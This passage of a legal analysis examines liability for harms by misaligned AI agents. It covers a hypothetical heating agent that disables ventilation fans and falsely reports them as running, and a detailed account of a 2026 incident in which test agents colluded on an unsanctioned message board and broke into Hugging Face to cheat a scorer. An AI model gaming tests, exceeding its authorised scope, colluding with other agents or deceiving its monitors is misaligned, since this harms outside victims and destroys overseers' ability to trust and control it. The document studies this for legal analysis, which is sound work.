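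Krook describes five scenarios, including a misaligned agent, a deliberately criminal user and a user nobody can identify. For each, he considers the liability of the user, the AI, the developer and the hired worker, giving 20 outcomes. He finds somebody clearly liable in only one, where the user asked for the crime. This count makes the gap in liability look larger than it is. Five of the 20 outcomes concern the AI itself, which courts cannot convict under current law, and one guilty human is enough to avoid a gap in any scenario. The misaligned agent is still a serious problem, because the hired worker is the only person who might be guilty in that scenario.

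Prosecutors may concentrate on whoever was closest to the harm. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, they found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, as Mukherjee and Chang recount. Krook worries that the police will have a similar reason to pursue hired workers when nobody can identify the AI's user.

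His reforms could make this worse. He proposes strict criminal liability for users and hired workers when a danger is common knowledge, but a freelancer who sees only one small job would struggle to recognize a fraud. He also considers making it a crime to bypass a model's safeguards. That would be fairer because the user has acted deliberately, but it would need an exception for researchers. Neither reform would do much about an agent that misbehaves when nobody has bypassed its safeguards.

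### Recklessness and criminal negligence

Suppose the friend whom the heating agent poisoned had died. Nobody intended the death, but under the Model Penal Code a reckless killing is manslaughter. Gervais and Nay would therefore look at the decision to deploy the agent, following their approach in *The Phantom Agent*. If the company knew the agent might turn off ventilation fans and released it without adequate safeguards, it may have consciously disregarded the risk, even though it could not know whom the agent would poison.

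Much depends on whether the court considers the risk to one house or the risk from the whole release. If the agent fails once in 10,000 runs, the danger in any one house looks small, but a million runs would mean about 100 poisonings. The defense would stress the risk to each house, but the prosecution has the better argument for considering the whole release, because the company made one decision about all the houses. The prosecution would still have to show that the risk was unjustifiable, which is much easier if a cheap lock on the fan would have removed it.

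Recklessness is less useful for the crimes that AI agents seem most likely to commit. Theft and fraud generally require intent, and the main federal computer-crime statute requires intentional access. A developer that recklessly releases an agent that steals does not commit theft, just as a homeowner who carelessly leaves a gun where a burglar finds it does not commit robbery.

Recklessness also requires actual awareness, which gives developers another reason not to test. Gervais and Nay reply with the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as knowledge. They suggest that courts could infer willful blindness when a company declines to test an opaque system for a high-risk use. The US Supreme Court set a stricter standard in a 2011 patent case, requiring that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of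 it. A company that cancels a test because early results looked bad might meet that standard, but one that never thought of the test would not.

Criminal negligence does not require that the defendant was aware of the risk. But an English court said in 1925 that the defendant must have shown such disregard for life and safety that the conduct amounts to a crime. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* identifies the need to establish predictability and well-defined standards of care as a major obstacle to such charges. It is hard to prove that a developer fell far below the standard when the industry has not agreed on one. Common industry standards would make some prosecutions easier, but they would also protect companies that followed them.

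A legislature could instead create an endangerment offense, which punishes creating a danger even if nobody gets hurt. The Model Penal Code already makes it a crime to recklessly put someone else at risk of death or serious injury. Gervais and Nay would consider similar offenses for deploying inadequately controlled AI in high-risk settings. Prosecutors could then charge a company for releasing a dangerous agent without proving that anyone intended what the agent did next. The offense would need a narrow definition, since almost every useful agent creates some risk.

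### When the company is the defendant

Since 1909, federal courts have convicted companies for crimes that employees commit within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This resembles an employer's civil liability, but it requires a guilty employee, and a large developer may have no single employee who knew enough to be guilty.

In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, allowing jurors to add together what different employees knew. An AI company might have testers who know that an agent breaks into computers and a sales team that knows customers will connect it to the internet. Together they know that customers are about to get a dangerous product. But adding up their knowledge does not produce an intention to hack anyone, so this approach works only for crimes that depend on knowledge.

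Krook favors systems intentionality, an Australian theory that a company's state of mind can be found in its policies and procedures. In 2024 some judges of Australia's High Court reasoned similarly in a civil case about a college that had removed safeguards from its enrollment process. An AI company that removed a permission step because it slowed down sales would likewise have revealed something about its attitude to risk. It seems right to distinguish that company from one that worked hard on safety and failed, which would not have revealed such an attitude.

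In the United Kingdom, an organization can be convicted over a death even if no individual is found guilty. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, it is guilty if the way it managed its activities caused the death and was a gross breach of its duty of care, and if senior management played a substantial part in the breach. If the heating agent's developer ignored repeated reports of disabled fans, a prosecutor could rely on the whole pattern of decisions. The penalty is a fine rather than imprisonment.

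### Do AI systems have intentions?

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the premise that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do. If liability depends on intention, people could escape it by giving the job to a program. Ayres and Balkin therefore propose two rules:

- The law should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
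- Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the law should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers what a person was actually thinking mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some awareness that others would find his messages threatening. Otherwise, people might censor themselves for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

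This approach works well for its main examples, defamation and copyright, where the remedy is usually money. It works less well in a criminal court, where the defendant would be a person rather than the program. To convict a human thief, prosecutors would have to prove that the thief meant to steal. If they could imprison an engineer for carelessness when a program did the stealing, the engineer's liberty would be at stake, so the reason for considering a defendant's state of mind would apply in full.

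Gervais and Nay agree that an AI system may not have a mind, but they do not think legal intent requires one. Courts cannot observe intentions, so they infer them from conduct, and they also attribute intentions to companies. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, depending on how independently it acted, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it was and where it was deployed. The conduct would then count against the human or company behind the AI, without making the AI a legal person.

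Researchers tested persistence by asking an agent to build a web server while introducing obstacles such as missing files and permission errors. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In a second experiment, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licenses, and some agents invented budget limits without being told to bluff. These results show that agents can behave purposefully, but persistence in a lawful programming task is weak evidence of whether an agent will break the law. The bluffing is more relevant because it shows agents choosing deception as a means to an end.

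Gervais and Nay are more cautious about criminal liability than Ayres and Balkin are. Gervais and Nay argue that an agent's apparent purpose only helps to show what risks its operator must have known about, and does not give the operator a guilty mind. They would often prefer civil liability or regulatory penalties to prosecution.

### An agent that hides its actions

Suppose the heating agent learns that the company's staff switch the ventilation fan back on whenever they see it is off. The agent starts turning the fan off and reporting it as running, and the friend dies.

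If a human caretaker had done this, the false report would be some of the best evidence against him, because people rarely hide what they believe is innocent. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, the report can likewise be a sign that the agent acted purposefully and did not simply malfunction. But it also helps the company, because it suggests that the staff did not know about the danger. Ayres and Balkin would give less weight to what the staff believed and ask whether a reasonable company would have relied on the agent's own reports when a cheap airflow sensor could have checked them.

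The table applies each view to a possible manslaughter charge, although neither article discusses such a case.

| What the company did | Ayres and Balkin | Gervais and Nay |
|---|---|---|
| Saw false reports in testing and released the agent anyway | Guilty, because this was unreasonable | Probably guilty, because this was reckless |
| Skipped a standard test that would have revealed them | Guilty, because this was unreasonable | Negligent, but not reckless unless it knew of the risk or was willfully blind |
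| Tested carefully and installed a sensor, which the agent also deceived | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The two views differ in the second row, where Gervais and Nay's is the better rule for a crime that can lead to prison. But under their rule, a company again benefits from not testing. A legislature could address that by creating a separate offense, punishable by a fine, of running a high-risk agent without monitoring that is independent of the agent's own reports. A prosecutor would then need to prove only that the monitoring was missing.

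In the last row, a person has died and nobody is guilty of a crime. A careful employer whose nurse secretly poisons a patient is not guilty either, but in that case the police can arrest the nurse. The friend's family would have to rely on a civil claim, and they would do best under a rule that does not require fault.

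## One incident under every regime: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Hundreds of AI agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside account by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, appeared the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three spent six days at OpenAI without payment.

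### What the agents did

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program using a known flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards off to measure what the models could do. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

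OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Instead, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on what Wijk and colleagues call an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. They got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded private code and data. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

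Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours, agents had found a way to generate correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check their records and reject those answers. The scorer did not check the records, so the agents could have gotten full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

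Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more, but on either account the agents were trying to pass the test by cheating.

The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them recognized the attack was outside the assignment. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because the activity was malicious. None alerted a human, and in about 1,300 records the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering it.

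The figures on motive are rough because Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyze the records. They caught GPT-5.6 Sol making errors and worry that it described the agents too charitably.

### What OpenAI knew beforehand

Starting in May, agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission. Some used Hugging Face accounts that did not belong to them. An internal team noticed some message-board activity and forbidden internet access at the time.

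On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents in ExploitGym that were using a message board and moving through OpenAI's network, but decided the test could continue. A week later the agents' heavy traffic knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI then discovered that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The company paused some tests, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the new runs.

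OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. It also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signs could have prompted an earlier response. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about the danger. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

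According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

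The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance. Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the return of money that OpenAI improperly obtained, and the surrender of any profits from those practices. He also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

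Those penalties could be tiny or enormous. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

But if a court counted every person who read a misleading safety claim, one million readers would mean $2.5 billion for each defendant.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously, has published detailed reports and has strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). There was no sign of a ruling or a formal court answer from OpenAI as of November 23, when The News International published *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

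### Why a state would choose public nuisance

A public nuisance interferes with a right that the whole public shares. Traditional examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. A driver who only loses ten minutes at the roadblock usually cannot sue, but the state can ask a court to have the road cleared, which lawyers call abatement.

The remedy can go well beyond clearing a road. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous.

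This claim suits California because the state need not show that OpenAI sold anything, that anyone was physically injured or that an AI agent committed a tort. The state can also try to prevent further attacks rather than seek compensation for this one. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Florida's complaint over ChatGPT also included negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, but it concerned alleged deaths and a chatbot with millions of users.

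OpenAI could answer that the agents harmed one company and a few account holders, not the public. Bonta would have to show that the danger extended beyond them. He alleges that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk, and the number of alleged incidents would help him if he can prove them.

OpenAI could also argue that nothing is left to abate, since it has stopped using the research model and rebuilt some of its systems. Bonta's best reply may be OpenAI's report in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring, which suggests the problem was not confined to one model or one test.

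Some courts also resist using nuisance law as a substitute for regulation. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. The deception claim against OpenAI looks safer for California, because the court can compare what the company promised with what it did. OpenAI would probably argue that its assurances were too general to be false, or that the state's count of 80 incidents includes minor ones that nobody would expect it to announce.

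### If Hugging Face sued for negligence

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California for the cost of investigating the break-in and repairing its systems. Hugging Face has shown no public sign of wanting to sue, and OpenAI (2026) announced the incident under a headline about the two companies partnering to address it.

In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have good evidence of carelessness. OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, OpenAI had trained the model for persistence, and its staff had known about a message board since at least June 27. Each factor was known to somebody before the test resumed, although perhaps nobody had connected them.

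The link between the breach of duty and the damage is also fairly clear. If OpenAI had kept the tests paused until it understood why the agents were communicating, this attack would not have happened. OpenAI would reply that it fixed the weaknesses it knew about and that the agents escaped through one nobody had discovered. Hugging Face could answer that those fixes did not address the agents' tendency to look for a way out.

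OpenAI's strongest defense is that Hugging Face lost only money. In 2019 California's highest court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, since they had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that compromising a server damages it even when the machine still works. It would probably lose on this point, though the outcome is uncertain enough that OpenAI might prefer to settle. (If the claim survived, OpenAI could still ask for a reduction because flaws in Hugging Face's own systems had helped the agents.)

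### The custody comparison

The facts resemble those of *Dorset Yacht* quite closely. OpenAI had confined the agents on its own computers and could have shut them down. It had also seen them get around restrictions, and its staff let the test continue after an alert.

Hugging Face was also a foreseeable victim, as the custody cases require, much like a yacht moored beside the island. It hosted material related to the tests, and agents had already gone there in May.

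OpenAI would argue that on June 27 its staff saw agents roaming inside OpenAI's network, not attacking anyone else. The forbidden internet access in May weakens that argument. But the negligent supervision claim would probably still fail for the same reason as ordinary negligence, because Hugging Face has a bill for staff time and security work rather than damaged property like the yacht company's. The New York bank decision might help Hugging Face because it allowed a negligent supervision claim over a purely financial loss, but California courts do not have to follow it. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty not to release agents that commit crimes would cover the loss only if starting an internal test counted as a release.

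### Was there a product?

A product claim fails earlier because there was no sale. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but running a model in an internal test is not distribution under product law.

Hugging Face could point out that OpenAI does sell access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would respond that the agents in the test differed from the version customers get. It found that agents' tendency to compromise outside systems in ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software it uses in its public products. The European directive would not help Hugging Face either, because only individuals can claim under it.

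If OpenAI had sold the agents, a design claim would have been promising. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Removing impossible tasks would probably have been a cheap safeguard. However, the tasks belonged to the test rather than the model, so a court might not treat them as part of the product.

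### Was it an escape from a keeper?

If a court applied animal law, OpenAI would clearly be the keeper, and the agents did escape. The rule for wild animals would still fit poorly, because it covers only categories of animal likely to injure people. The rule for a dog known to be vicious is more promising. OpenAI's on-call staff had seen the agents' behavior, and their knowledge would count as the company's, so OpenAI could not easily defend itself by saying that senior leaders had not understood the reports.

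OpenAI said in its public reply that every major lab has identified the same problem. If so, the tendency may not be abnormal for the category, which could help OpenAI. Hugging Face could answer that few models had received so much training in persistence. But both animal rules apply only to physical harm, so neither would cover what happened.

A claim that the testing was an abnormally dangerous activity would fail for the same reason. OpenAI's report also suggests that better isolation and monitoring would have made a large difference. That supports a negligence claim but undermines this one, because Hugging Face would have to argue that no amount of care would have been enough to prevent the attack.

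Weil designed his punitive damages for near misses like this one. But plaintiffs normally have to win compensation before they can get punitive damages, so punitive damages would be unavailable if every claim for compensation failed because the loss was financial.

### Did the agents leave their task?

Employer liability would be Hugging Face's best private claim if a court would apply it to software. A human employee who broke into the same servers would have committed a civil wrong under California's computer-crime statute, which lets victims recover the reasonable cost of checking what an intruder altered. The claim would therefore not fail just because the loss was financial.

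OpenAI's strongest defense would be that the agents were on a frolic, because it had told them to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail. That instruction would not be decisive under the motive test, which depends on whether the agents meant to serve any of OpenAI's purposes.

The agents were trying to get a passing score, which suggests that they took their task too far rather than abandoning it. But OpenAI wanted an honest measurement, and a faked score would have spoiled it. The agents were a bit like a trainee who wants to do well at work and breaks into another company's office to find out how her employer marks its exams. The break-in is of no use to her employer, and courts could reasonably disagree about whether it is part of her job.

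Some agents moved further from the assignment. They ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents cheat. This looks more like a frolic, though OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate.

OpenAI would probably be liable under the enterprise-risk test. It reported that all current frontier models sometimes find unintended ways to score well. It gave persistent agents impossible tasks and let some of them run for days, so an elaborate attempt to cheat was a characteristic risk of the project.

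Yao's rule would probably let OpenAI avoid liability. The agents' records link the attack to an objective a human had set, so Yao would treat the agents as contractors, and neither report suggests that OpenAI knowingly approved the break-in.

### Surrender, a capped fund and a guilty mind

Under the Roman rules, OpenAI could have handed over the research model instead of paying. It would probably have kept that option, because it did not know about the attack while it was happening.

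Hugging Face is one of the few victims with the expertise to run a surrendered model. But it would be receiving a model that had broken into its own systems, and every additional copy would be another security risk. OpenAI's response was more useful. It locked the model's weights away and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the model. This reduced the danger but did not compensate Hugging Face.

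A capped fund would not have helped much either, since OpenAI can pay for a cleanup. The fund might have paid Hugging Face sooner, but the cap could only have reduced what OpenAI owed.

There is no evidence that any human had the mens rea for a hacking offense, since neither report suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The staff who let the test continue on June 27 may have been careless, or even reckless if they recognized a serious danger to outsiders, but neither is enough for a crime that requires intent.

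The closest thing to evidence of a guilty mind is in the agents' own records. After noting that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, one agent continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A prosecutor could use that passage to show intent if a human hacker had written it, but here it would not help to convict anyone.

### The results compared

The table assumes that a court is willing to apply each rule to AI agents. The last column shows how the results would differ if one fact changed and the agents had physically ruined some of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI would have been no more careless, but several private claims would be much stronger.

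| Regime | Main obstacle | Likely result | If the agents had ruined servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The loss is financial | Probably fails | Probably succeeds |
| Duty to control someone in custody | The loss is financial | Probably fails | Probably succeeds |
| Product liability | OpenAI did not sell these agents | Fails | Fails |
| Wild animal | No physical harm, and personal injury was unlikely | Fails | Probably fails |
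| Animal known to be vicious | No physical harm | Fails | Could succeed |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | No physical harm, and more care would have helped | Fails | Probably fails |
| Employer liability, motive test | Cheating may not have served OpenAI | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Employer liability, enterprise-risk test | The attack must be a characteristic risk of the project | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |
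| Roman surrender | The model is dangerous to hand over | OpenAI pays or surrenders it | OpenAI pays or surrenders it |
| Criminal law | No human intended the attack | No conviction | No conviction |
| Unfair competition, brought by the state | Proving that OpenAI misled the public | Could succeed | Could succeed |
| Public nuisance, brought by the state | Proving a continuing danger to the public | Uncertain | Uncertain |

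## Whether harm from misaligned AI is an accident

OpenAI calls the attack on Hugging Face unexpected, and California calls it foreseeable. They seem to disagree about whether it was an accident, but people use that word in at least four senses:

- Nobody intended the harm.
- The person who may have to pay did not intend it.
- Nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.
- Nobody was at fault.

If a driver looks at his phone and hits a pedestrian, the crash is an accident in the first two senses but not the last two. If a porter with a spotless record attacks a guest out of spite, the attack is not an accident in the first sense, but from the hotel's point of view it may be one in the second and third.

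The developer of the heating agent did not intend to poison anyone, so the poisoning was an accident in the second sense. Whether it was an accident in the third sense depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Lior (2024) writes in *Holding AI Accountable* that alignment failures are foreseeable in general, though any specific one is extremely hard to foresee. She thinks courts should consider only the general risk, because companies could otherwise use the alignment problem to avoid liability altogether. Under that approach, harm from misaligned AI is seldom an accident in the third sense. It could still be an accident in the fourth sense if the developer knew that some risk remained and had taken every reasonable precaution.

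### Austin's donkeys

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin imagines two neighbors whose donkeys graze in the same field. One neighbor comes to dislike his donkey and shoots the animal he thinks is his, then finds that he has killed his neighbor's. In a second version he aims at his own donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he kills his neighbor's. Austin asks which killing was "by accident" and which "by mistake", and leaves the reader to answer.

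The first would naturally be called a mistake and the second an accident. In the first version, the man hit what he aimed at but was wrong about what it was.

From the developer's side, the heating agent's case looks like that of the first donkey. The developer rewarded low gas bills, thinking this would produce the efficient heating customers wanted, and got an agent that was very good at lowering gas bills. The case of the agent that misread its air sensor is more like that of the second donkey, but so are some cases of misalignment. Suppose the developer had also penalized unsafe air, and the agent had learned to keep the air safe only in houses like those used in training. The developer would have aimed at the right thing, but training would have produced something else.

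Rudrum (2013), in *Shooting a donkey*, doubts that Austin's distinctions always hold up, and Austin warned against expecting one label to fit a complicated event. Austin quotes an 1874 case about an asylum attendant who meant to run a clean bath. A colleague's question distracted him, and he turned on the hot water while a patient was still in the tub, scalding the patient to death. The parts of the heating case also need different labels. The developer's choice of reward was a mistake and the poisoning was an accident, but the agent turned off the fan on purpose, at least in the sense that it chose to do so because this lowered the bill.

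Austin also points out that an excuse may be good enough for one harm but not another. Someone who treads on a snail can say he did it inadvertently, but that doesn't excuse treading on a baby, because he should have been looking. A developer likewise needs a better excuse when its AI poisons a guest than when it words an email badly.

### An employee's crime as an employer's accident

Insurers and courts have to decide what "accident" means, because a company's general liability policy typically covers an injury only if an accident caused it. The most difficult case on the word's meaning is the California Supreme Court's *Liberty Surplus Insurance Corporation v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction Company, Inc.* (2018).

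Ledesma & Meyer assigned an employee, Darold Hecht, to a building project it managed at a middle school in San Bernardino. In 2010 a 13-year-old student sued, alleging that Hecht had sexually abused her and that the company had been negligent in hiring, supervising and keeping him. The company's insurer, Liberty, paid for the defense but asked a federal court to rule that it did not have to. The trial judge sided with Liberty, reasoning that the company had hired Hecht deliberately and that the hiring was too remote from the abuse.

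A federal appeals court referred the question to California's highest court, which rejected that reasoning. It defined an accident as "an unexpected, unforeseen, or undesigned happening or consequence". Courts must apply the definition from the insured's standpoint, because the policy is a contract between the insurer and the insured. Nobody in California can insure against liability for their own willful acts, so Hecht's abuse could not be an accident for him. For the company, it could be an unexpected consequence of careless hiring.

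The ruling concerned Liberty's duty to defend the company, which requires only a possibility that the policy applies. It did not establish that the company had been careless. It also does not extend to people who injure others by deliberately hitting them. In 2009 the same court held that an assault was not an accident, even though the attacker had unreasonably believed that he was defending himself.

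Ehrlich (2018), who argued the case for the construction company, reports in *We meant it when we said it* that lower courts had often said the unintended results of a deliberate act could rarely be accidents. Justice Goodwin Liu agreed with the result but thought the majority had confused the accident with the company's conduct. He wrote that the company hired Hecht on purpose, so the accident was the abuse and the injury that followed. His reasoning is easier to apply to AI, because a developer also releases its model on purpose.

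### Would a developer's policy pay?

Suppose the heating agent's developer has the same insurance policy as Ledesma & Meyer, and the poisoned friend sues the developer for negligence. If an employee's deliberate crime can be an accident from the employer's standpoint, the agent's purposeful act should also be able to count as an accident from the developer's.

The insurer could reply that Hecht was a separate person, whereas the agent is the developer's own product and did what training taught it to do. But an accident does not require a second person. California's highest court had already decided in 1959 that a supplier's policy covered aluminum doors that failed unexpectedly after installation.

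A court might instead treat the developer as the agent's employer. The developer would probably keep its insurance coverage in that case too. United Policyholders' *Liberty Surplus Insurance Corporation v. Ledesma and Meyer Construction Co., Inc* (2017), a brief supporting the construction company, says California courts have repeatedly upheld coverage for employers who are vicariously liable for their employees' intentional wrongs.

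The insurer's better argument is that the developer expected the harm. To win her negligence claim, the friend has to show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen this kind of injury, but the insurer only has to pay if this developer did not expect it. She can show both, as victims of careless drivers routinely do. But evidence that the developer ignored warnings strengthens her negligence claim and weakens her claim on the policy. If engineers watched the agent turn off fans in testing and released it anyway, the insurer could argue that the developer expected the poisoning. A developer that never tested the agent would more easily get its insurer to pay, which gives developers another reason not to test.

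Statistics alone should not be enough to show that a developer expected the harm. A developer whose agent will run a million times can expect some failures, just as a delivery firm with thousands of vans expects some crashes every year, and the firm's insurer still covers those crashes. The harm is harder to call an accident if the developer knows what causes the failures and doesn't fix it.

### AI exclusions in 2026

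Insurers can avoid this argument by excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for harm arising out of generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Another law firm, Jones Day (2026), notes that the form is optional but expects many insurers to adopt it because the industry relies heavily on ISO's wording.

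Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions of the exclusion. The broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and what insurers call personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. The second removes only the coverage for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers a company's products and completed work, so it should concern the heating agent's developer most.

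The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and managers of benefit plans. It applies to the use or development of AI, and even to breaches of legal duties concerning AI. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that the definitions in this year's filings do not distinguish a company's internal AI tools from services it buys. An insurer could therefore refuse to cover a claim against a hotel over an AI agent that someone else built.

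In July 2026 it was still unclear how widely insurers would use these forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, and she expected rapid adoption. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at ISO's parent company, Verisk, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. No court had interpreted them in a leading case. McMullin thought some insurers might charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them, and that older policies might cover those risks because they do not mention AI.

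The ISO forms exclude harm based on the technology involved, whatever the system was trying to do. If both heating agents run on a language model, the forms probably exclude harm from both the one that misread its sensor and the one that was trying to lower the bill. Lawyers would then argue about whether the harm arose out of generative AI, rather than whether it was an accident. The forms also suggest that insurers think courts might otherwise treat such harm as accidental, since a policy needs to exclude only what it might cover. Wide adoption of the forms would be a problem for Weil's plan to make developers buy insurance, because the plan needs insurers willing to sell it.

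### Does the system's aim matter?

There is a simple argument that "accident" is the wrong word for misalignment:

1. An event is not an accident if something chose it for what it would achieve.
2. A goal-directed system chooses its actions by whether they lead to its goal.
3. A misaligned agent that hacks a bank to make money has therefore chosen the hack for what it would achieve.
4. So the hack is not an accident.

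The second premise is true by definition. The first is true only for the first sense of "accident". A dog that attacks a mail carrier's leg is aiming at the leg, but its owner can truthfully say he never meant it to happen. *Liberty Surplus* reached a similar result for a person who acted deliberately.

The argument also covers fewer harms than it seems to. The heating agent chose to turn off the fan, but it did not choose the poisoning, which did nothing to lower the gas bill. The argument is much stronger for theft, fraud or blackmail, where the harm is the means to the agent's goal, because the agent gains the money the victim loses.

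The agent's aim may be relevant to liability even though only a person can act deliberately in law. A wolf is not a person either, but its keeper's liability depends on what wolves tend to do. The objection that nobody chose the hack, because software is not a person, is a good reason not to convict the software, and theories that attribute intentions to AI have not yet changed the legal position.

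The agent's aim affects what the developer should expect next. A cracked sensor is bad luck, and replacing it fixes the problem. But an agent that aims to lower the gas bill may get around a lock on the fan. A developer that has seen one poisoning should therefore expect more, even if it cannot say how they will happen. The first poisoning may have been an accident from the developer's standpoint, but it would be much harder to call the second one an accident.

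### How each legal regime describes the harm

Each regime already implies whether harm of this kind is an accident. The last column shows whether the company can avoid liability by saying it did not intend or expect the harm.

| Regime | How it treats the harm | Does "we did not expect it" help? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | A malfunction | No |
| Design defect | The result of a poor design | Sometimes, if the risk was unforeseeable |
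| Wild animal | An expected risk of keeping it | No |
| Employer liability, within the job | A worker's wrong, which the business must pay for | No |
| Frolic | Somebody else's deliberate act | The company is not vicariously liable anyway |
| Custody | Carelessness about another's deliberate act | Yes, if a reasonable custodian would not have expected it |

The frolic rule is the only one that helps the company if the agent seems to have had its own purposes. After *Liberty Surplus*, a developer could tell one court that its agent was pursuing its own ends, and another that the same event was an accident its insurer should cover, without contradicting itself.

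Lior would not let the developer argue that an AI agent was on a frolic, acting for its own purposes, because she thinks AI agents serve only the purposes people code into them. That view is hard to reconcile with the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency.

### Whom people blame

Jurors bring their own ideas about accidents to court. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not, and either a dry season made many people ill or heavy rain prevented any harm. Each participant read one of the 12 versions and rated Jarvis's blame from 1 to 7.

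Knowledge affected blame the most, accounting for about 22 percent of the variation once the other factors were set aside, compared with about 4 percent for the kind of agent. People were as willing to say the robot knew about the pollution as to say the employee did, even when they could choose the more cautious phrase "had information".

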